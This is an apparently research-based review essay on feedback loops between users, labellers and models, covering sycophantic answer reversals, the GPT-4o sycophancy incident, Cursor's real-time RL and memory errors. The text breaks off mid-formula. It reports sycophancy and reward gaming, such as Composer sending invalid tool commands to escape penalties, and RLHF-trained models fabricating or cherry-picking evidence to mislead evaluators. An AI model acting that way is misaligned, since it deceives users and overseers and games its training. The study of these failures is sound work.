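When someone edits a model's answer, a developer can use the edited version directly as a label, although the person may only have preferred a different wording. A thumbs down doesn't show what was wrong or give the developer a corrected answer. The user may have found a factual error or disliked the tone of a true answer.

An objection in conversation can give the right answer, give a reason or just express doubt. It affects the model's next reply, but it changes the parameters only if a developer later trains on the conversation. A saved instruction, such as "remember that our office is in Sydney", can affect later conversations without any training, because the software stores it outside the model and inserts it into those conversations until somebody deletes it.

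### How models react to mistaken objections

Sharma and colleagues showed, in work first released in 2023, that chatbots may abandon a correct answer when a user merely expresses doubt. Soon afterwards, Laban and colleagues' FlipFlop experiment measured the effect of asking "Are you sure?". *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) reports that models in the experiment reversed about 46 per cent of their answers and that accuracy fell by 17 per cent on average. The fall in accuracy was presumably smaller than the share of reversals because some of the abandoned answers were wrong.

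SycEval, a 2025 test by Fanous and colleagues, therefore separately counts changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right. *PARROT* (2025) reports that models gave way in about 58 per cent of cases on this test, mostly by changing a wrong answer to a right one. This result is less reassuring than it looks, because a model that adopted every suggestion would correct all its mistakes. In the version of the test that *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) describes, a simulated user argues for the true answer whenever the model's first answer was wrong.

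The balance reverses when the objection gives no such help. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes a test in which two models faced the same kinds of pushback whether they were right or wrong. They changed right answers to wrong ones 41.8 and 43.1 per cent of the time, but changed wrong answers to right ones only 12.5 and 14.0 per cent of the time. At the first model's rates, pushback lowers accuracy whenever

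a × 0.418 > (1 − a) × 0.125

which holds if more than 23 per cent of the first answers were right.

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, compared bare pressure with evidence. If a model's first answer was right, a simulated user proposed a wrong one and asked whether the model was sure. If the first answer was wrong, the model received a reference note supporting the right one, presented either as a plain note or as the user's opinion. The figures are averages over four sets of questions:

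| Model | Right to wrong, under pressure | Wrong to right, after a note | Wrong to right, same note as user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

The two Llama models gave up right answers under pressure more often than they corrected wrong ones when given the evidence. The comparison is rough, because the questions a model gets wrong are usually harder. Qwen3-8B is about the same size as the larger Llama model but gave up right answers far less often, so size alone does not explain the problem.

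Larger and newer models can be much less likely to give way when challenged. Alnasser and colleagues put 2,310 challenges to each of 14 models, ranging from "I don't think that's quite right" to accusations that the advice could cause harm. GPT-5.2 abandoned its original claim in 0.8 per cent of replies, while an older DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters did so in 40 per cent. Overall, the models kept the claim in 65 per cent of replies, softened it in 18 per cent, dropped it in 15 per cent and replaced it in 1.5 per cent. The researchers did not classify the first answers as right or wrong, so a low rate of abandonment could mean that a model kept correct claims or that it kept wrong ones.

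They also found that models apologised in 33 per cent of replies but kept their claim in 59 per cent of those. A developer who reads conversation logs therefore can't take an apology as a sign that the user was right, or even that the model changed its answer.

### Learning from conversation logs

A mistaken objection can affect other users if a developer trains a model on the conversation. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, examined two large public collections of chats. In the 109 conversations they labelled by hand, more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, and praise was rare. Some of the praise came from users who had persuaded a model to answer a harmful request.

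Liu and colleagues had a stronger model rewrite answers that users had complained about, either with the complaint in view or from the original question alone, and fine-tuned two smaller models on the results. Including the complaint raised scores in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short questions. On WildBench, which has longer and more detailed questions, it lowered scores in all four, in one case from 51.7 to 31.8. They suggest that learning to guess at unspoken wishes may make a model follow explicit instructions less closely.

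The language model used to detect feedback was also a source of error. In the fully labelled conversations, it found only 36 per cent of the feedback, and 39 per cent of the messages it flagged contained no feedback.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, dispute the conclusion that user feedback is too noisy to be useful. They planted errors in good answers and asked models to improve them with or without a simulated user's comment. The comment raised the share of errors fixed from 86 to 96 per cent for a large model and from 43 to 78 per cent for a small one. Real complaints from logs raised the rates from 70 to 89 per cent for the large model and from 26 to 53 per cent for the small one. But automatic judges often missed the improvement. When the large model resolved a real complaint only with the feedback, the judge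 preferred the improved answer 34 per cent of the time.

These results show that true corrections are valuable, but they provide little evidence about false ones. The comments on planted errors were accurate by design. For the real complaints, success meant doing what the user had asked, so a model that replaced Canberra with Sydney at a user's request could have counted as a success.

Many complaints also apply to only one person. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the next person who asks may not want a vegan one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a language model decide which complaints should change the answer for everyone, and it selected 47.9 per cent of them.

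*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a training system that splits a user's message into parts and checks whether every valid answer to the original question must satisfy each part. If so, the part changes the model's default behaviour. If only some valid answers would satisfy it, as with a request for a cooking analogy, a separate component learns when to apply it. Unclear or conflicting parts have no effect. However, the model itself sorts the parts, so it can classify a misconception it shares with the user as a requirement.

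Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train on users' follow-up messages without sorting them first. For each word of its original answer, the model calculates how the probability would have changed if it had seen the user's next message:

signal = log [P(word, given the question and the later message) / P(word, given the question)]

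Training makes words with a positive signal more likely and words with a negative signal less likely. Suppose the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.9, but would give it only 0.3 after seeing the mistaken objection. The signal is log(0.3/0.9), or −1.1, so training makes the right answer less likely for other users too. If the probability fell only to 0.88, the signal would be −0.02 and training would change almost nothing. With this method, a model that easily accepts false corrections in conversation also learns them easily.

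In practice, useful feedback outweighed the harm. After training on 14,000 conversations selected for feedback, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 83.9 to 85.0 on an instruction-following test and from 62.5 to 63.3 on a test of knowledge and reasoning. With unselected conversations, the gains were smaller or absent, and the score on hard mathematics and programming tasks fell from 14.0 to 13.4. These averages cannot show whether the model learned particular false corrections. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method by itself does not distinguish benign from adversarial feedback.

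### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released the update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users too much and encourage their anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025) attributes the model's sycophancy to too much weight on short-term feedback. In a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes, including some to memory and training data, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

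This explanation fits the covariance result that a small reward advantage for agreement can make agreement much more frequent. But OpenAI called the explanation an early assessment and published no measurements, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

OpenAI's checks before release failed for several reasons. The automatic tests gave good results, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares the results, people seemed to like the update. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts and released the update. The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because both relied on users' approval, so a bias towards agreeable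 answers would have improved the results of both.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, allow behaviour problems to block a release even when A/B results were good, and let volunteers try some updates first. It continued to use user feedback but planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

### Retraining every few hours

Some developers now train on user reactions almost continuously. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how Cursor, which makes programming tools, trained its Tab model on whether programmers accepted or rejected its suggestions. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. In March 2026, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reported that the company could release a new version of its Composer model as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor converts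 users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the model's parameters and tests the new version for serious losses of ability. In an A/B test, the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28 per cent, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 per cent.

The training also taught Composer to avoid penalties. At first Cursor discarded examples in which Composer had sent an invalid command to a tool, so Composer learned to escape the penalty by sending invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed the first problem by counting invalid commands as failures and the second by changing the reward.

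Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to expose with real users, who have work to finish, than in a simulation. That is plausible for failures that users notice. But Composer usually receives feedback within an hour, and a programmer may keep faulty code or reject a correct edit in that time. The published results count users' reactions, so they can't show whether the code became more reliable.

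### Errors in stored memory

An error can also persist without any change to a model's parameters. Agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks, often save records of their work and consult them later. If an agent copies a flawed record and saves the result, its memory contains the mistake twice.

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested rules for adding records to the memory of three agents. One answered questions about health records, one planned a car's path and one identified attacks on a network. The table shows the percentage of tasks each completed correctly:

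| What the agent adds to its memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Everything | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Results that a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Results that pass a check against the known answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Saving everything made two agents clearly worse and left the third almost unchanged. Xiong and colleagues call the last row human evaluation, but they simulated the human evaluator using the known answers, so the row represents a person who never makes a mistake.

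A fallible judge can also do harm by deleting good records. When the researchers removed records that seemed to have led to poor results, the network agent's score rose from 63.3 to 67.7 per cent with accurate judgements, but fell from 60.7 to 53.1 per cent with the language model's judgements.

Even deleting the record that contains an error may not remove the error. For example, an agent might wrongly conclude that a certain button saves a file and store that as a rule. It then presses the button in later tasks and keeps records of them. If somebody deletes the rule, the agent can infer it again from those records. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou call this error reproduction in *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026). They found links between old and new rules that are consistent with it, but these links do not prove that the old rules caused the new ones.

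One proposed remedy is to keep the records of an agent's earlier actions but use each rule inferred from them for only one task. This achieved the highest success rate in seven of nine combinations of model and test. The agent can still infer the same wrong rule again, because the records remain.

Other evidence in memory can limit the damage. *MemDoctor* (2026) planted wrong values in an agent's memory, which raised its failure rate by 43 percentage points. At the end, 80 per cent of the planted errors remained in memory, and 97 per cent of the wrong answers cited them. The failure rate rose by 10 points when other records or images still supported the right answer, and by 68 points when they did not.

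The errors in these experiments came from the agents or the researchers, not from mistaken users. A user's false instruction could persist in the same way, and there may be no other record on the subject. OpenAI reported that memory had sometimes worsened ChatGPT's sycophancy, but it had no evidence that memory broadly increased it.

### The dilemma of deference

How readily should a model accept correction? The difficulty follows from four premises:

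1. Users make both true and false corrections.
2. A model often cannot tell from the message which kind it has received.
3. A model that accepts every correction will accept the false ones.
4. A model that resists whenever it is confident will keep its confident mistakes.

If all four are true, no fixed degree of deference avoids both kinds of error.

The case for deferring to human corrections is that people often have information the model lacks, such as their own test results or news of an event after its training. They also notice mistakes that no developer thought to test for. If a model accepts a wrong correction in a single conversation, the harm may be small, because the user already held the false belief.

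One argument for a model resisting a correction is that its answer may still be probably right after a user objects. If an answer has a 95 per cent chance of being right, the odds that it is right are 19 to 1. Suppose users are ten times as likely to object to a wrong answer as to a right one. An objection then reduces the odds to 1.9 to 1, so the answer is still probably right. This argument only works if the model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model that is 95 per cent confident in a common misconception would reject a correction from a user who knows better.

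Premise 2 is the easiest to challenge, since a model could respond to evidence and ignore mere insistence. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) proposes this standard and tests eight widely used models in conversations with five messages from each side. Under sustained pressure, the models tended to give way. When told to put accuracy first, they tended to become cold and dismissive instead.

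Ma and colleagues tried to train models to resist pressure but still correct their mistakes when shown good evidence. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B to resist pressure on a fact-checking task, it gave way 33 points less often, but it also corrected its mistakes about 50 points less often when shown good evidence. On questions about little-known subjects, the same kind of training improved both behaviours. Training for both at once succeeded in 9 of 16 combinations of model and question set, so the two goals often conflict, but not always. The researchers found that many of the same internal components drive both behaviours, which may explain why it is hard to change only one.

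Their reference notes always supported the right answer, so a model could have done well by believing every note. But real users can support a false correction with a convincing argument. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that misleading suggestions reduced models' scores by 34 per cent when the suggestions included a wrong justification written by another model, compared with 11 and 7 per cent for two other kinds of suggestion. The suggestions came before the model answered, but a model that defers to evidence would also be vulnerable to false corrections after it answers.

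Developers can reduce the risk by letting a correction affect the user's current conversation but keeping it out of training until somebody has checked it. This keeps a false correction from affecting other users, but it also delays true corrections, and the model repeats its mistakes to everyone else in the meantime.

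## Why people approve an error that a model repeats

Suppose a doctor mislabels a mole "malignant", a model trained on that label gives the same answer, and a second doctor approves it. The records now contain three matching verdicts, but the last two may add no evidence that the mole is malignant. A model that has memorised the label repeats it whether it is right or wrong, so its agreement doesn't show that the label is correct. A doctor who approves the answer because the model gave it adds no new information either.

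### What agreement is worth

Suppose 10 per cent of the labels in a collection are wrong, and each label has only two possible values. A checker who hasn't seen the labels, and is right 90 per cent of the time, goes through 1,000 examples. The checker agrees with 810 of the 900 correct labels and, by making the same mistake, with 10 of the 100 wrong ones. Of the 820 labels on which they agree, 10 are wrong, or about 1.2 per cent:

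P(label wrong | agreement) = (0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.012

A model that has memorised all 1,000 labels agrees with every one of them, including the 100 wrong ones, so a label it agrees with still has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. Yet the model is right on 90 per cent of these examples, the same as the independent checker, so we can't tell from a checker's accuracy how much its agreement should reduce our doubt about a label.

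| Checker | Agrees with right labels | Agrees with wrong labels | Doubt after agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, right 90% of the time | 90% | 10% | 1.2% |
| Makes the same mistake on half of the wrong labels | 90% | 50% | 5.8% |
| Has memorised the labels | 100% | 100% | 10% |

Each time a checker or model agrees with a label, it multiplies the odds that the label is right by how often it agrees with right labels divided by how often it agrees with wrong ones. This factor is 9 for the independent checker and 1 for the memorising model, which leaves the odds unchanged.

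Adding reviewers who share a bias can make the problem worse. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, describe a rater who wrongly prefers the longer of two chatbot replies. The company asks further reviewers, human or AI, whether the choice was right, and they approve it because they also favour long replies. If the company's software starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the label is right and multiplies them by 9 for each approval, three approvals raise the odds to 6,561 to 1. But if these reviewers would have approved the longer reply whether or not it was better, the true odds are still 9 to 1.

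Yang and colleagues prove that the usual method of combining judgements can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label because it treats the judgements as independent. Further checks do not help if their results would be just as likely with biased reviewers as with a correct label. Their own method allows for both explanations and can request a fresh label or refer the case to an arbiter. In simulations where shared bias made repeated checks unreliable, it reduced the combined cost of errors and checking by a modest 4.65 per cent on average, compared with a method that estimated correctness and bias separately. It is guaranteed to make the best choices only if the developer already knows how the biases affect reviewers.

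### Anchoring, automation bias and justified trust

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, especially if it is plausible. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1974, and it can occur whatever the source of the answer. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people with this bias also discount information that contradicts the machine. They may miss signs of an error, or consider the system's judgement better than their own.

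A person can accept most of a model's suggestions without being biased. If the model is right 95 per cent of the time and the person working alone is right 80 per cent of the time, the person does better by accepting everything. Checking can make the labels worse. Suppose a reviewer corrects 60 per cent of wrong suggestions but changes 10 per cent of right ones to wrong ones. Among 100 suggestions from this model, the reviewer fixes 3 errors and introduces 9 or 10. If the model is right 80 per cent of the time, the reviewer fixes 12 errors and introduces 8.

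Whether trust is justified therefore depends on how accurate the model is on the cases in question. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) describes an experiment in which people checked the boxes that a model had drawn around objects in images. Those who could see how uncertain the model was about each box edited the low-uncertainty boxes less often than those who could not. Trusting the uncertainty estimates in this way is sensible if they are reliable, but otherwise it is automation bias.

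A person can be right to trust a model and still pass on its errors. Suppose the person accepts every label from a model that is right 95 per cent of the time, which is more often than the person would be. Each wrong label repeats a mistake the model already makes, so training on these labels cannot correct those mistakes. The person's own labels would contain more errors, but many would probably be on other examples, so some of the labels could counteract the model's mistakes.

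### Experiments with suggested labels

Pre-annotation means showing a labeller a model's suggestion to accept or change. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The screen presented each figure as an AI's answer, but the researchers had chosen the figures and planted the errors. Each worker checked ten tables, and the results cover the last seven, four of which came with a wrong figure.

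Half of the participants only had to say whether a figure was wrong, while the others also had to enter the right one. The extra work led people to accept more wrong suggestions but reject fewer right ones, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 per cent against 66. The difference in accuracy disappeared when the researchers took account of age, attitudes and other characteristics. Even with no loss of accuracy, the extra step can do harm in a feedback loop, because an accepted error supports the model's existing mistake, whereas rejecting a right suggestion usually works against what the model has learned.

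Whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong had no lasting effect, and neither did the offer of a £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants. The strongest predictor was people's attitude to AI, which 1,230 of them had described in a survey a week earlier. Those who viewed AI favourably accepted more wrong suggestions. Sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but also rejected more correct suggestions. Their suspicion may have helped mainly because more than half of the suggestions were wrong. It could lower accuracy with a model that is nearly always right.

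Participants caught 82 per cent of errors such as swapped digits and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 per cent of the errors they couldn't spot without understanding the reporting rules. No group worked without suggestions, so the experiment can't show how many mistakes the suggestions caused. Many people probably could not have answered the hardest questions on their own either.

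Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara did include such a group in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025). They hired 410 people, who made over 7,000 annotations of excerpts from recorded community conversations. The main test used 200 excerpts about vaccines and the pandemic in New York and 20 possible labels, such as "Family & Friends" for someone's reason to get vaccinated. Five people judged each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some annotators saw no suggestions. Others saw labels from OpenAI's GPT-4, which were either listed below the text, listed and identified as AI suggestions, or already highlighted on the form.

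Without seeing any suggestions, the majority of labellers chose 40 per cent of the labels that GPT-4 had picked. With suggestions, the figure was between 81 and 87 per cent, depending on how the form presented them. Identifying the source as AI made little difference, so much of the effect may be anchoring rather than trust in AI. Suggestions also made labellers agree with one another more often. All five chose 8 per cent of GPT-4's labels without suggestions and 38 per cent when the form highlighted them in advance. Researchers often take agreement between labellers as a sign of quality, but here the labellers agreed partly because they had all seen the same suggestions.

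The suggestions did not save time. People took an average of 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with suggestions from GPT-4. Those who saw suggestions also had to answer a question about how helpful they were, which may explain the difference. They felt more confident and believed they understood the task better, but failed simple test questions about as often as people who worked without suggestions.

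The two sets of labels would support different conclusions about the community. Without suggestions, 4 of the 200 excerpts received the label for people who based their decision to get vaccinated on data. With suggestions, 19 did. Either count could be wrong, because these labels require interpretation, and people working without suggestions often disagreed. Suggestions can also draw attention to something a labeller missed. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on inferring facts about speakers from what they say, a model inferred from the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!" that the speaker was likely vegetarian, which human labellers had overlooked. The project showed people the model's answers only after they had recorded their own, so that their independent labels could be compared with the model's.

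### When people stayed critical

Other experiments found much less influence. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021) asked 21 students, in three groups of seven, to classify tweets by their attitude to government measures against the pandemic. One group received no suggestions, another received suggestions from a model trained on 200 tweets labelled by experts, and the third received them from a model that the researchers kept retraining on each student's own answers.

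The researchers measured accuracy on 60 tweets with expert labels. Students without suggestions were right 71 per cent of the time, those given suggestions by the fixed model 91 per cent and those given suggestions by the updated model 83 per cent. From the first round to the second, the share of suggestions that students accepted barely changed, going from 73 to 72 per cent with the fixed model and from 68 to 69 per cent with the updated one. If good suggestions had made the students careless, these shares should have risen. Students often corrected the model when it mistook a passing mention of protective measures for a comment on government policy, for example in a report that Naomi Campbell had travelled in a protective suit.

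However, the 60 test tweets contained hardly any wrong suggestions. They came from the same 200 tweets the researchers had used to build the model, and in the group with the fixed model, 97 per cent of the suggestions matched the experts' labels. The model had been right on only 68 per cent of the expert-labelled tweets held back from training. The accuracy figures therefore show that students benefit from good suggestions, but provide almost no evidence of how they respond to bad ones. Students with the fixed model would have scored 97 per cent by accepting every suggestion, so their main fault on these tweets was changing correct ones.

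Retraining on the students' own answers did not generally make them accept more suggestions, but individual students differed widely. The researchers excluded one student who had spent less than a second on each tweet and accepted almost every suggestion. In an ordinary labelling project, that student's labels might have gone into the training data.

Ambiguity probably explains part of the difference between experiments. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had at least 11 people name each object in four well-known image collections, starting from a proposed category. For a smaller sample, they also collected answers without a proposal. The proposal clearly influenced answers in Pascal VOC and for kitchen objects in COCO, but its influence was weak or absent in KITTI, which consists of street scenes. They attribute the variation to how ambiguous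 the objects look and how distinct the categories are. A statistical correction reduced the bias by up to about half.

If so, suggestions have the most influence on the examples that people find hardest, which are often already mislabeled. The second dermatologist has little reason to overrule the model on an uneven mole that misled the first.

### Reasons for a choice nobody made

An experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) suggests that people can explain their approval of an answer without having checked it. Fifty online workers compared pairs of chatbot responses, chose the better one in each pair and then wrote their reasons on a separate page. Four times per worker, this page presented the rejected response as the one they had chosen.

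The workers failed to notice 91 per cent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 workers missed all four of theirs. One had chosen a response that explained how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. When the page instead showed a response that called Lucifer a planet, the worker praised it as "specific and accurate". Some other workers gave reasons that matched their original choice, so they may have half remembered it without objecting to the swap.

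The test was hard because the page did not show the responses side by side. Many workers may also have had no strong preference to remember, since they agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1 per cent of the time, barely more than chance. But people who label data make many such close choices, and a written reason does not prove that the person made the choice it explains.

Wu also tested 15 AI models that developers might use in place of human raters. Nine of them almost always objected when told that they had chosen the other response, as long as their earlier reasoning was still in view. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 1.5 per cent of the time when its reasoning was in view, but 51.7 per cent of the time when it had given only its choice. Swapped choices would be hard to detect later. When Wu reversed a random 10 per cent of the labels used to train a reward model, the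 model's accuracy in predicting preferences fell by only 0.9 percentage points.

### Grading a model on labels it influenced

Labels that people copied from a model can also make the model look better than it is. Schroeder and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the model's labels that are right, and recall is the share of right labels that it finds. When the answer key came from people who had worked without help, GPT-4's average score was 0.47. The same answers scored 0.79 when the key came from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions, so the increase came from the change of key and not from a better model. For one label, about health education and support from community organisations, the score rose from 0.20 to 0.76.

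Llama, a model from Meta, also scored higher against labels from people who had seen its suggestions (0.79) than against labels from people working alone (0.44). It scored 0.62 against GPT-4's labels, so its labels matched GPT-4's more closely than those of people working alone. A model from another company is therefore not necessarily an independent checker.

*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) describes a related problem with X-rays. Fifty-one secondary-school students looked for arthritis in 50 knee images, once with and once without help from a deliberately imperfect model. The model had been trained on labels from a public collection. When the researchers graded the students against those same labels, the model's help raised accuracy from 60.4 to 65.3 per cent.

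One radiologist and two trainees then graded the images without seeing the old labels or the model's answers. They judged 23 of the 50 images too uncertain to count as either healthy or arthritic. On the other 27, the model's help raised the students' accuracy only from 78.4 to 80.8 per cent. This difference was not statistically significant in the main analysis, although two secondary tests detected a small gain. Seeing the model's answer had raised the students' agreement with the old labels by 7.7 points on the uncertain images and 2.5 points on the others. The model had mostly helped students match the old labels on images that the experts could not classify.

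The old labels may have been right. The three readers agreed only slightly when they graded the images separately, and they may have applied a stricter standard than the people who labelled the collection. Baltay and colleagues also did not find that the model matched the old labels especially often on the disputed images. But a company that tested this model only against the public labels would have reported a clear benefit that the second set of expert labels does not clearly support.

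### Models that become more convincing

In most of the experiments so far, the suggestions did not change in response to what people approved. The updated model in the tweet study did learn from the students' answers, but only to predict their labels. Training on preferences, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), rewards a chatbot for answers that people approve, so it could make the chatbot's mistakes more convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this possibility.

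In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people hired through the freelance site Upwork had three minutes to decide whether the chosen answer was right. They could consult the story as they decided. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge it. They could run the program and write their own tests.

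The researchers trained the question-answering model with two different reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from general preferences between chatbots. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people usually checked programs with a few simple tests. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that people approved:

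| Task and reward | Change in approval, points | False positive rate | Share of all judgements that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% to 65.1% | 42.9% to 58.5% |
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% to 70.2% | 40.8% to 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | Up 18.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% |

The models' actual accuracy barely changed. Wen and colleagues found that the trained question-answering model invented or cherry-picked evidence to support wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' tests.

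An increase of this size would make human approval much weaker evidence that an answer is right. Suppose 10 per cent of a model's answers are wrong and people approve 80 per cent of the right ones. If they also approve 41 per cent of the wrong ones, 5.4 per cent of approved answers will be wrong. If they approve 65 per cent of the wrong ones, that share rises to 8.3 per cent, close to the 10 per cent among all answers.

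### Bugs in the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to build on this work but found serious faults in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads), but the training program cut them off after fewer than 500. According to a check with another model, 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened stories lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not receive the story at all. The chatbot therefore usually could not find the right answer, and the reward model could not recognise it, but the chatbot could still earn a higher reward by sounding convincing.

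They repeated one of the three experiments, the one with general preferences, but gave both models the full story and used a newer chatbot. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas it had stayed close to 50 in the original experiment. They then shortened or left out the stories again, as in the original, but kept the newer chatbot. It learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The missing text alone therefore doesn't explain the original result, and the older model may also have contributed.

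Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information on purpose, because real evaluators often lack the time to check a long text. But their paper did not mention this and presented the training as standard practice. Chandna and colleagues think the reported effects are probably much larger than ordinary training would produce.

The human judgements are still valid. People had the story, yet they approved more wrong answers from the trained models, whose rewards had not depended on the story. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can become more persuasive without becoming more accurate when neither it nor its reward model can check the facts. Developers may face this situation in specialised subjects, where raters cannot easily verify an answer.

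Chandna and colleagues measured only accuracy and reward in the corrected experiment. They did not ask people to judge the new answers, so the 28 per cent that were still wrong could be more convincing than before. They also did not repeat the programming experiment, where the training program had shortened about a third of the problem descriptions too. Nobody has measured how much this affected the result. Chandna and colleagues do accept the general argument that training for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they say that this has already happened in products trained on users' reactions.

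### Labels that are human in name only

Sometimes the supposed human judgement comes from a chatbot. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), a September article on the news site 404 Media, reported that several contractors lost their jobs for using AI in work meant to improve OpenAI's models. Contractors on some of these projects read real conversations with ChatGPT and rate its responses. One contractor said colleagues used AI "all the time" and employers often fired people for it.

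The internal rules that Cox obtained forbid the practice. They also bar the people who review contractors' work from using AI or detection software, which the rules describe as unreliable. Reviewers instead look for signs such as repetitive wording or very fast work. Mercor, which hires some of the contractors, said its contracts prohibit using language models and that it immediately removes anyone it catches.

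Cox relied on internal documents and four anonymous contractors, and does not estimate how many labels came from AI. Dismissals are a poor guide to that number because a contractor who copies only a chatbot's choice between two responses leaves no wording for reviewers to recognise, and reviewers could mistake an honest worker's style for a chatbot's.

Another contractor, who had worked on models for various companies, admitted to choosing responses at random or deliberately picking the worst. Random choices would add errors, but probably fewer than one might expect, because about half would be right by luck. If 5 per cent of raters chose at random, they would reverse about 2.5 per cent of all labels, or 5 per cent if they always picked the worse response. By the flip formula, either would slightly shrink the differences between the reward model's scores but leave their order unchanged.

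A contractor who copies a chatbot's choices may make fewer mistakes than one who guesses, but the mistakes follow a pattern. If the chatbot favours long or flattering responses, the copied labels will too. Contractors who use the same chatbot will also agree with one another, so a company that compares their answers may take a shared error for a reliable label. Because the company records these labels as human, a developer who later wants to train only on independent human judgements can't filter them out.

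## When a feedback loop increases error and when it reduces it

Each round of retraining can reduce a model's error even if reviewers approve some of its mistakes, as long as they correct most of them. If they accept nearly everything, the mistakes remain, and training may add more of the same kind.

An error persists if the next model makes it too. It is amplified if the share of cases it affects grows from one model to the next. This growth often slows and stops at some level, and it is called runaway growth if it never levels off. An error can also persist while affecting a smaller share of cases. If one model wrongly calls 5 per cent of harmless moles malignant and the next model does so for 3 per cent, the second model may still have inherited all of its mistakes from the first.

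### One round as a formula

In each round, people label new examples, some of them with the model's answer in view, and the next model trains on those labels. The formula below is a simplified illustration with invented numbers, not a description of a measured system:

next error = c × [(1 − a)h + a(u·e + o(1 − e))]

- e is the share of the current model's answers that are wrong.
- h is the error rate of independent labels.
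- a is the share of labels that people give with the model's answer in view.
- u is undercorrection, the share of wrong suggestions that people leave in place.
- o is overcorrection, the share of right suggestions that people change to wrong ones.
- c is the model's own amplification, its error rate divided by the error rate of its training labels.

Suppose people label 1,000 moles, 800 of them with suggestions from a model that is wrong 5 per cent of the time. People labelling without suggestions are also wrong 5 per cent of the time, so the other 200 labels contain 10 errors. People leave 38 of the 40 wrong suggestions uncorrected (u = 0.95). They also change 1 per cent of the 760 correct suggestions to wrong labels, which adds about 8 errors. The new labels contain about 56 errors, so if c is 1, the next model is wrong 5.6 per cent of the time.

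The error stops changing when the next error equals the current one. Separating the terms that contain e gives

e = c[(1 − a)h + a·o] + c·a(u − o)·e

and solving for e gives the fixed point:

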